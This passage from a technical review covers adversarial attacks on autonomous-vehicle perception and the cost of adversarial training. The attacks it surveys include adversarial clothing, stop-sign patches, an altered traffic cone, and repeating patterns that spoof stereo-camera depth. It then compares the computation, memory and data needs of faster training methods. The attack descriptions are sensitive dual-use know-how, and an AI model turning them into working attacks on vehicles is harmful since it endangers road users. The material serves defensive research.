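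Training with square patches alone didn't help even against a patch attack. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik searched for the worst position for each rectangle, whereas these squares were placed at random, which may explain the difference. Larger patches didn't help either. In a version with 16 small squares per patch, doubling the patch's width cut precision under the AdvTexture attack from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a big patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from it.

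The gains vary a lot with the training method, the detector and the attack. Choosing the small squares at random instead of by gradient lowered precision under AdvTexture to 14.2%. With a different detector, DN-DETR, the full method reached 56.8% under AdvCaT but only 16.8% under AdvTexture. A developer couldn't have predicted which clothing would evade the detector without testing both. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, object that adversarial training always relies on assumptions about the attacker's tactics. They too are promoting a rival method, a system that moves its camera to get a better view. PBCAT shows that the assumptions can be fairly broad, but the objection still holds for attacks that don't target the trained network at all.

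### Attacks on depth sensing

A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions. Nearby objects shift more between the images than distant ones:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the cameras are 0.12 m apart. The back of a car 10 m away then shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. The system measures this shift by looking for a small area of one image in the other. If stripes on the car repeat every 4 pixels, the area matches almost equally well at a shift of 12.4 pixels, which would put the car 6.8 m away, or at 4.4 pixels, which would put it 19 m away.

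*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) uses repeating patterns to control the distance a stereo camera measures. The paper traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, and the attack needs no gradients or knowledge of a network's weights. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, the patterns made an obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In the braking test described earlier, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The attack also worked on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, and a model that combines stereo with lidar.

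Adversarial training of a recognition model doesn't address this attack because the model already labels a car with stripes on its back correctly as "car". The error is in the distance, which is calculated separately, so the recognition loss stays low however wrong the distance is. If a standard matching algorithm calculates the distance, it has no weights to train. Developers could adversarially train a neural depth network, but the striped area fits several distances, so the network would have to learn to use other clues, such as the edges of the car.

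The existing defences that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tried were ineffective. Their own defence compares how well the candidate matches fit and suppresses suspicious depths. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, told the University of Florida that the team wanted to fix the cause "instead of just adding more data". She also pointed out that a fence with regular stripes can cause the problem without an attacker. That makes it worth fixing even for a carmaker that doubts anyone will project patterns onto traffic.

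### From missed frames to missed stops

The sign and detector results above count errors in single images, but a car acts on many images in a row. When Wang and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks that worked in up to 71% of frames, the car always stopped in time. Their simulator dropped detections at random, at the miss rate measured for each distance range. Real misses may come in runs, which would help the attacker, so this result is somewhat optimistic.

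In *AdROD*, Wu and colleagues put a SysAdv patch, optimised around a car's braking, on a stop sign in a driving simulator. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, it missed the sign more often as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, the undefended car still missed more than 10% of stops when the researchers fully matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack. AdROD's continuous mode missed none. The experiment compared AdROD only with the undefended detector, so it is unknown how many stops the adversarially trained detector would have missed.

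Commercial cars also have the sign memory described earlier, which keeps a sign until the car passes it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. Wang and colleagues tested four car models from best-selling US brands, and only two of 30 combinations worked. Those two hid the sign every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the successful attacks had a reported transfer rate below 20%, so published rates understated some attacks as well as overstating others.

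Memory can also defeat a patch that works only at close range. In the outdoor *AdROD* test, the printed patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 m, but had no effect between 20 and 12 m. A car with this kind of memory would already have stored the sign before the patch took effect. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some attacks that had succeeded in about 50% to 90% of frames had success rates of 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

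The same memory makes a false sign easier to plant, which affects how much adversarial training helps. Suppose training cuts an attack's success from 70% to 20% per frame, about the size of the gain on stop signs, and a car with memory sees the sign in 20 independent frames. The chance of hiding the sign in every frame falls from below 0.1% to almost zero. The chance of making a false sign appear at least once falls only from almost 100% to 99%. The training therefore helps most against hiding attacks, which the car's memory already protects against, and hardly at all against false signs. The *AdROD* comparison covers only attacks that hide or misreport real objects, so it doesn't measure protection against false signs.

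Some attacks on other objects do cause crashes in simulation. Wang (2024), in *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, altered the shape of a traffic cone so that Baidu's Apollo software did not detect it with either camera or lidar. The simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. Altering the cone's shape changes the lidar's measurements as well as the camera image, so training a camera network on noise or patches covers only part of the attack.

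## What does adversarial training cost in computation, memory and data?

Training with a ten-step attack takes about eight to eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. It needs little extra memory, but reaching high robust accuracy requires far more training images. Retraining a car's own network adds no delay while the car is driving, whereas a filter uses computing time on every frame.

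### How many passes an update takes

In ordinary training, each weight update takes one forward pass and one backward pass. PGD with K steps adds K more pairs of passes before the update. If every pair takes equally long, training takes K + 1 times as long, so a ten-step attack turns a 24-hour run into 11 days. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which scaled PGD training up to ImageNet, multiplies the ordinary training time by the number of steps, which would give 10 days for the same run.

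Both estimates are a little high, because an attack step does less work than an update. In an update, the backward pass carries the gradient from layer to layer and also works out a gradient for every weight. Each job takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and an attack step needs only the first. If a forward pass costs 1, an update costs 3 and an attack step costs 2:

cost compared with ordinary training = (2K + 3) / 3

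With ten attack steps, training requires 23/3, or about 7.7, times as much computation, so the 24-hour run takes 7.7 days. It takes 11 days if the program also computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them.

| Attack steps | Example | Without unneeded weight gradients | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FGSM training | 1.7× | 2× |
| 5 | MA²T on UniAD | 4.3× | 6× |
| 7 | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5.7× | 8× |
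| 10 | Common CIFAR-10 setting | 7.7× | 11× |
| 40 | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 27.7× | 41× |

TRADES takes more computation because it also uses the unaltered image. Bartoldson and colleagues counted its operations with PyTorch's built-in counter and found that a ten-step update takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary update. The attack steps take 20, the final update on both images takes 6, and the remaining 1 computes the model's output on the unaltered image, which the attack tries to move the model away from.

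Li and colleagues put the typical overhead at 10 to 30 times in the AdvAE paper, depending on the attack. By the lower count, that corresponds to attacks of about 14 to 43 steps, which includes their own 40-step MNIST training. Their ten-step CIFAR-10 training reaches 10 times only by the higher count. Faster algorithms use fewer steps, and one in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) comes within 0.1 points of multi-step training on a small CIFAR-10 network.

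Object detectors can take a lot of computation to train even with one-step attacks. Choi and Tian's method attacks three losses separately, which takes one forward pass and three backward passes to the image. Comparing the three altered images takes three more forward passes, and updating the model on the worst one and the clean original counts as six passes. The total is 13 passes, or 4.3 times the computation of an ordinary update.

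These ratios measure operations, not training time. If ordinary training spends part of its time waiting for images to load, the slowdown from adversarial training will be smaller than the formula suggests, because adversarial training spends longer computing on each image.

Few studies of driving networks report training times. Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD with five attack steps on eight A800 GPUs, and one epoch took a day. By the formula, an ordinary epoch would take between 4 and 5.5 hours. UniAD's original training lasted 20 epochs, so adversarial training of the same length would take 20 days. The team instead fine-tuned the finished network for three epochs. Two more days of training lowered its planning error under PGD only from 1.72 m to 1.68 m.

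Testing many settings multiplies the training time. Zhang and colleagues also compared 11 combinations of noise in UniAD's modules and repeated each experiment 20 times. At three days per training run, this would take their machine 660 days, so they presumably had more machines or shortened the runs.

### Why memory doesn't grow with the number of steps

A network must store its layers' outputs, called activations, from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. PGD can discard them after each step and keep only the altered image, so a ten-step attack can reuse the same memory at each step. This works because the weight update treats the finished image as fixed and doesn't need a gradient through the attack.

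The most demanding single pass therefore determines peak memory, and this is usually the weight update:

peak memory ≈ weights + weight gradients + optimiser state + stored activations

The memory needed for the weights, gradients and optimiser state depends only on the network and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight. With Adam and 4 bytes per number, a network with 100 million weights needs 1.6 GB for all three.

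The memory needed for activations grows with the number of pixels. A nuScenes camera image has 1,600 × 900 pixels. If the first layer halves the width and height and produces 64 channels, its output has 23 million values per image, or 138 million for six cameras, which take 0.55 GB. The same layer's output for one CIFAR-10 image takes 0.00007 GB. Later layers add to the total, although they usually work at lower resolution. If the network also learns from three earlier frames and the gradient passes through all of them, the activations take four times as much memory.

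The hardware researchers use is consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained AdvAE with ten attack steps on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card with 11 GB of memory. Zhang and colleagues used five attack steps for UniAD, but on eight processors with 80 GB each. This is a rough check, since the networks also differ and we don't know how much of the available memory training used.

Memory limits how many images fit in a batch. TRADES processes a clean and an attacked copy of each image together, which roughly doubles the stored activations, so about half as many images fit. Methods that mix clean and attacked images in each update, such as Choi and Tian's, have the same effect.

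Developers can spread a batch over several machines. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* used 50 machines with 32 ImageNet images each, for a total batch of 1,600, and kept three more machines as backups. When training a driving network, each processor may have room for only one set of camera images, so eight processors would give a batch of eight. Developers can also process several small batches in turn and add up their gradients before changing the weights. This takes the same number of operations as processing one large batch, but any layer that relies on batch averages still computes them from only a small batch.

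A third option is to save memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass to every attack step and to the update. Ten-step training then takes the computation of 34 forward passes instead of 23, which makes it almost 50% longer.

### When a filter saves computation

Training a filter in front of a frozen model costs more than it might seem, because every attack step still has to pass through the model. Let f be the cost of a forward pass through the protected model and g the cost of one through the filter:

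- Retraining the model: 2Kf + 3f
- Training the filter: 2K(f + g) + 2f + 3g

With ten steps, retraining the model takes 23 passes through it, while training the filter takes 22 passes through the model and 23 through the filter. Freezing the model saves only the pass that computes its weight gradients, so training the filter takes more computation than retraining if the filter needs more than about 4% of the model's computation per pass.

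Freezing the model also saves some memory, because it no longer needs weight gradients or optimiser state, which would take 1.2 GB for 100 million weights with Adam. Some of its activations don't have to be stored either, since a frozen convolution can pass the gradient back without its own input. But the filter adds activations, and its first and last layers work at the full resolution of the image, so total memory may well increase.

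Using one filter for several models could save computation. Suppose a carmaker has several sign classifiers that each take 24 hours to train normally, and a filter that needs as much computation as one classifier. Retraining a classifier with ten-step PGD takes 7.7 days. Training the filter with one classifier takes 45 forward passes per image, or 15 days. The table shows the total days, assuming every training run has the same number of updates.

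| Classifiers to protect | Retrain each one | Filter, one classifier per update (AAA) | Filter, all classifiers in every update (AdvAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 23 | 15 | 45 |
| 6 | 46 | 15 | 90 |

The method of Vaishnavi and colleagues takes as long as retraining the classifiers when there are two, and eight days less when there are three. But a filter that has to suit three classifiers may need more updates than a filter for one. If it needs three times as many, training it takes 45 days, much longer than retraining the classifiers.

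AdvAE's ensemble training computes a separate attack for each classifier, so under these assumptions it saves time over retraining the classifiers only if the filter also protects others without more training. Training a filter with three classifiers takes 45 days, and retraining six classifiers would take 46, so the filter would have to protect at least three that it wasn't trained with.

The published results for AdvAE and AAA show this kind of reuse only on small greyscale images. For now, a carmaker should count only the classifiers it has when it trains the filter, and expect to retrain the filter when it replaces one of them.

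### Why robust training needs more images

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need more data, using examples with many noisy features. In a small version of their setting, each example has 10,000 features. Each feature equals either the label (+1 or −1) or its opposite, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 6. A simple classifier can use a single labelled example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. It then gets more than 99% of new examples right, because the noise in the weights largely cancels out over so many features.

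An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 lowers the classifier's accuracy to about 28%. Most of the weights' size comes from noise in the single training example, and the attacker can push every feature in the harmful direction, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Averaging four examples halves the noise and raises accuracy under attack to about 97%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that in such a setting, where one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

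A shortage of data also causes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked new images peaks and then falls. Training for more epochs can therefore use more computation and make the network less robust, even when its clean accuracy is still improving.

Developers usually set some images aside, attack them after each epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* does this with ten-step PGD over 100 epochs. If the developer sets aside a tenth of the images, these tests add about 10% to the computation needed for ten-step training, and the network has fewer images to learn from.

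More images are a better remedy, and they can be synthetic. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues drew most of their 500 million training samples from 300 million images made by three generative models, so their best network processed most synthetic images only once or twice. One of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy, higher than the previous record.

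Image quality also matters. With the worst generator, adding images soon stopped helping. The researchers estimated that, with ten times as much computation and poor images, the network should be 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. With good images, the network should be 3.6 times larger and the dataset 2.7 times larger.

Synthetic data will probably be harder to use for driving than for image classification. When a generator is asked for a picture of a truck, the request provides the class label, but training a detector also requires a box around every object, and training a planner requires a safe path. Developers could get some of these labels from an existing model, at the risk of passing on its mistakes.

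### Scaling laws and the current records

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to more than 200 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10. For very good synthetic images, the main formula is:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. The figure is higher partly because the attack raises the computation per update from the equivalent of 3 forward passes to 27, and partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, about 145 on average here.

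The laws showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same budget, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. The laws also predicted that a network half the most efficient size would need only about 10% more training to reach the same loss. The extra training is worthwhile for a car, because a smaller network needs less computation on every frame.

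Their largest network reached 73.7% and took more than 10²¹ operations to train. They estimated that matching human accuracy, at about 90%, would take 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. At the same speed, one processor would take 27 days to perform 10²¹ operations. The estimate is for a billion times more computation than their largest run and assumes the same kind of network and training, so it is weak evidence of what better methods could achieve.

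Bunzel examined the RobustBench records in July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Progress on ImageNet has been much faster. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the leaderboard's best result at the time as 38.1%.

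The last improvement in both records came from a step applied after adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes this step, which replaces values close to their channel's average with the average itself before each activation function, so small changes within that range have no effect. This also removes gradients in that range, so part of the gain could be gradient masking, although AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't need gradients.

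The network that holds the CIFAR-10 record has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and almost the same clean accuracy, so its training probably also took about 10²¹ operations. MeanSparse added 1.6 points.

The ImageNet figure is a rougher estimate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a robust Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, each update takes as much computation as 9 forward passes, and a forward pass through Swin-L takes about 70 billion operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. If the record holder was trained similarly, it needed less computation than the CIFAR-10 network despite its larger images, because the CIFAR-10 network was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images with a ten-step attack.

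*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher CIFAR-10 accuracy without adversarial training, 76.6% at 8/255. Its network behaves randomly, and the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 draws. The result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, and the method still needs the kind of retest that lowered DiffPure's accuracy.

### The cost in the car

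Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not the number of calculations it makes, so it adds no delay in the car. A filter does add delay, because it has to process each image before the driving network can start. Wu and colleagues measured how much several defences slowed a small YOLO detector. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for vehicles and robots, the undefended detector processed 66.9 frames per second, or one every 15 milliseconds. The times in the table assume that each defence would slow the detector by the measured ratio on that computer too.

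| Defence | Time compared with the detector alone | Approximate time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1× | 15 ms |
| LGS (smooths areas with sharp changes) | 1.1× | 16 ms |
| SAC (finds and fills in patches with a U-Net) | 5.6× | 84 ms |
| JPEG compression | 6.7× | 100 ms |
| ObjectSeeker (runs the detector on many masked copies) | 96.6× | 1.4 s |

Wu and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as a typical deadline for perception. SAC meets this deadline, but a car at 30 mph travels 1.1 m while SAC and the detector process one frame, compared with 0.2 m for the detector alone. SAC isn't adversarially trained the way AdvAE is, but a U-Net of the same size would take just as long to run however it was trained. A car with six cameras would also have to filter six images at once, and few onboard computers could run six copies of such a filter in parallel without slowing down.

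The delay matters more than the computation used in training, because training happens once and the filter runs on every frame. In the example with three classifiers, the filter saved 24 forward passes per training image. Over 2 million training images, about as many as AdvAE used across all its epochs, that saves 48 million passes. A car with one camera running at 30 frames per second would use up that saving in 444 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would use it up in 27 minutes.

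Adversarial training can indirectly slow the car's perception if the developer chooses a larger network to recover lost clean accuracy. Making a convolutional layer ten times as wide, as in Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network, requires about 100 times as many calculations when both input and output channels increase tenfold. That is far more than most filters would add.

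## Can the cost be cut without losing the robustness?

On small images, training time can mostly be cut without losing robustness. Several methods now bring a CIFAR-10 classifier within a percentage point of the robustness that multi-step adversarial training gives, in little more than a third of the time. Results on larger images are less consistent, and researchers have tried only a few of the methods on object detectors.

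### One backward pass for two jobs

PGD training runs a backward pass for every attack step and uses only the last one to change the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use every pass for both jobs:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current change δ, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and compute the gradients for the weights and for the images together.
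3. Update the weights, move δ by a full step of ε, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch m times. Then go on to the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of updates the same, so training takes about as long as ordinary training. However, the attack is less accurate because the weights change between its steps and each new batch starts with a δ computed for other images.

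On CIFAR-10, Free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes to train a wide network, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for PGD, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than PGD's. On ImageNet at 4/255, however, Free training did worse than PGD with two steps. It reached 31.8% robust accuracy and 60.2% clean accuracy, while two-step PGD reached 36.3% and 64.1% but took 3.5 times as long. Using Free training on a much larger network, ResNet-152, almost closed the gap, but that network took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one, and a car would have to run it on every frame.

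Based on the earlier estimate for UniAD, Free training would shorten an epoch from a day to between 4 and 5.5 hours, but the ImageNet result suggests it would also lose some robustness.

### Attacking through the first layer

An altered image affects a network only through the output of its first layer. *You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to reduce the computation in most attack steps. It runs one full forward and backward pass to find the gradient of the loss at the first layer's output, then holds this gradient fixed for n attack steps that pass only through the first layer. After doing this m times, it adds up the weight gradients from the full passes and updates the network once. YOPO-5-3 (m = 5, n = 3) takes 15 attack steps with only five full passes.

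The low-compute steps may be partly redundant. If the first layer is a plain convolution with no activation function, the image gradient stays the same while p is fixed. Three steps of 2/255 in the same direction then amount to a single step of 6/255.

On a wide CIFAR-10 network, YOPO-5-3 trained in 476 minutes and reached 48.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while ten-step PGD training took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.0%. YOPO was 5.7 times faster overall but only about 2.2 times faster per epoch, because Zhang and colleagues trained it for 40 epochs and PGD for 105. A faster setting, YOPO-3-5, took 299 minutes, but its accuracy under attack was five points lower than YOPO-5-3's. Shafahi and colleagues later matched YOPO's best result with Free training on the same kind of network. The YOPO experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the method's value on driving images is unknown.

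### One step from a random start

FGSM training had a bad reputation because networks trained with it often had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work with a small change. They moved each image to a random point within the budget before taking the single step, then clipped the result. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, all with the same fast training schedule.

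| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

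Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as being as effective as PGD, but in their own table seven-step PGD is 4.6 points more robust.

Most of their speed-up also comes from changes other than the attack. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes to train a network past 45% robust accuracy. Seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% with a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once. Switching to a one-step attack cut this to 6.3 minutes. The attack therefore accounts for a factor of less than three, and the other changes can also be used with PGD.

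On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, it matched the robustness of Free training, which took 52 hours, but its accuracy on clean images was 3.5 points lower. Part of the time saved came from starting with images shrunk to 160 pixels, which cut an epoch from 96 minutes to 20. Shrinking suits photographs of a single large object, but a 16-pixel stop sign in a 640-pixel frame would be reduced to four pixels.

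Choi and Tian tested one-step adversarial training on driving images. They trained YOLOv4 on KITTI, and the gains described earlier persisted under ten-step PGD attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two scores of 0.0% in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays robust to the one-step attack it trains on but its robustness to PGD collapses.

FGSM takes a single step of size ε from the original image, which moves almost every value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Suppose the loss on a stop sign is 0.1 on the original image, 3 at half the budget and 0.1 at the full budget. FGSM trains the network only on the full-budget image, where the loss is so low that there is almost nothing to learn. PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the peak. With a random start, some training examples fall between the extremes. A step of 16/255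 removes this benefit because it carries the value to the edge of the budget from any starting point.

The training loss is a poor indicator of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness during FGSM training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracks an FGSM run by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. On a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, robustness fell by about 70% but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so gradient descent does very little to move the weights back.

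Other work looks at what the network learns during the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which the network learns to treat the attack's pattern as a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features shared by several classes. Both accounts are compatible with weight drift because they describe what changes in the network, not why training fails to reverse it.

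Developers have to run a stronger attack during training to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped when accuracy dropped. With this check, the two settings that had failed reached 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy, but only about 71% clean accuracy because training ended early. The PGD attack used for the check must also have enough steps. In the weight-drift experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing under ten-step PGD.

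### Remedies up to 2026

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by mechanism, such as random noise, adaptive step sizes and penalties on abnormal adversarial examples. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty fast methods on the same networks, without extra data. N-FGSM uses starting noise that can exceed the budget. GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients at neighbouring points disagree. FGSM-PGI starts from changes found earlier in training, and LIET removes label information. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for some of these methods. Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels.

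| Method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours | Memory on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 2.3 | 4.6 GB |
| Free | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 2.3 | 4.6 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 2.3 | 4.6 GB |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 10.0 | 6.8 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 44 | 19.6% | 3.1 | 18.6 GB |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 3.2 | 4.6 GB |
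| PGD | 44.3% | 116 | 17.0% | 7.9 | 4.5 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 7.9 | 4.6 GB |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training, but the large margins are over PGD without weight averaging. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights, adds six points to PGD on CIFAR-10 for about 1% more time, the largest gain for the added time in the table. LIET is half a point behind PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 and level with it on Tiny-ImageNet, and takes about 40% of the time.

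Some of these methods would scale badly to driving. GradAlign takes longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet. Other methods store an earlier perturbation for every training image, which would take 1.7 TB for 100,000 frames of 1,600 by 900 pixels (17 MB each, at 4 bytes per value). Settings that work well on one dataset may also work poorly on another. NuAT, another method in the comparison, reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where it should have been close to 20%.

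The weight-drift paper proposes using the running average of the weights to recover from a collapse. After each batch, the average becomes 0.9995 times its old value plus 0.0005 times the current weights. A collapse that takes 75 batches therefore replaces less than 4% of the average, which stays robust for a while. If accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best, the program replaces the current weights with the average and continues training.

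Together with a new training loss, this gave 50.5% on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of PGD, and no run collapsed. But only one of the four runs triggered a reset, so the evidence for resetting comes largely from that run, which recovered to 50.6%. When the threshold was ten points instead of eight, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.9%. Resetting also does not work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights. A carmaker would have to find a suitable threshold for each network. The largest images in these tests were 64 pixels square.

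### Borrowing attacks from other models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues addressed the weakness of one-step training differently, by computing some of the training attacks on other models with fixed weights. Training can mask a network's gradients, so that attacks computed from them are weak even though the network is still vulnerable. This masking doesn't weaken attacks computed on other models. For each batch, the developer chooses either the network in training or one of the fixed models, computes a one-step attack on it, and trains the network on the result.

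This can take very little compute, since a developer can generate the attacks on the fixed models once and store them. But stored attacks don't adapt as the network's weaknesses change, and the early filters trained on fixed examples had the same flaw. The method helped more against transferred attacks than against white-box ones. Wong and colleagues report that a random-start version of FGSM from the same work also failed against full-strength PGD, and suggest that its starting points were too restricted.

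Ensemble training could still be useful against an attacker who has only a substitute model. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that attacks transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone, the large part of the network that turns an image into features. The fixed models should therefore have varied backbones. Tramèr and colleagues tested their method on classifiers, including ImageNet ones, so its effect on a driving detector is an open question.

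### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers usually build a detector from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, add modules that locate and label objects, and fine-tune the whole network. Li and colleagues started with a public backbone that other researchers had already trained adversarially. They fine-tuned the detector with Free training (m = 4), using a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone.

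The table shows average precision at 50% overlap for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. The attack is 20-step PGD on the label loss at 8/255. All four detectors were adversarially fine-tuned with the same optimiser.

| Starting backbone | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full | 54.2% | 20.0% |
| Robust | Full | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Robust | One tenth | 69.7% | 32.2% |
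| Robust | Zero (frozen) | 64.5% | 30.0% |

The robust backbone improved both scores by more than 12 points, but only when fine-tuning changed it slowly. At the full rate, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. Training with full PGD gave comparable robustness but took 20 times as long.

The same tests cast doubt on some earlier detector results. Zhang and Wang found that attacking the worse of a detector's two losses during training worked much better than attacking their sum. Li and colleagues tested with smaller PGD steps and found no such advantage. SSD scored 19.6% with Zhang and Wang's method and 20.7% with the summed loss. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* claimed a score of 41.5% under attack, but its detector scored 0.7% in these tests. A better starting backbone seems to matter more than these changes to the training attack.

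On COCO, the recipe raised Faster R-CNN's precision under attack at 4/255 from 0.1% to 25.5%, but lowered its precision on clean images from 62.2% to 49.3%. The results for small objects are discouraging for driving. On COCO's stricter average over several overlap thresholds, the robust detector scored 15.0% on small objects in clean images, compared with 24.3% after ordinary training, and 5.6% under attack.

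A stronger backbone improves robustness. Replacing the ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer design of similar size, raised precision under attack from 25.5% to 32.4%. Li and colleagues then enlarged the backbone and shrank the other modules, which slightly improved precision both on clean inputs and under attack without slowing the detector.

Li and colleagues used the same approach in PBCAT, the training method that worked well against adversarial clothing. PBCAT repeats each batch eight times, starts from a robust backbone and takes about as much compute as ordinary training. They also used this recipe for the comparison detector mentioned earlier, which they trained on faint whole-image noise. That detector scored 30.5% against the AdvTexture clothing, while one trained on noise with Zhang and Wang's method scored only 1.4%. The robust backbone may explain part of the difference.

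These cost savings are the most relevant to cars because they work on detectors and on full photographs that include cars, people and stop signs. The photographs don't include driving footage, however. A public backbone is also cheap only because someone else has paid to train it, and attackers can download the same backbone and build their own detector on it, which gives them a good substitute model.

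### Smaller networks and smaller updates

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the robust version, the student has to give the teacher's answer even when its own input is under attack:

min over θ of E [ D(S(x + δ), T(x)) ]

Here T(x) is the robust teacher's output for the unaltered image, S(x + δ) is the student's output for the attacked image, and D measures the difference between them. Training changes only the student's weights, θ.

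Distillation saves computation in the car but adds to it in training. If the teacher is five times as large as the student, a ten-step update takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes through the student, plus five more for the teacher, which is about a fifth more than adversarially training the student directly. The car then runs a network one fifth the size of the teacher. A student detector would also have to copy the teacher's bounding boxes, and would learn to miss whatever the teacher misses.

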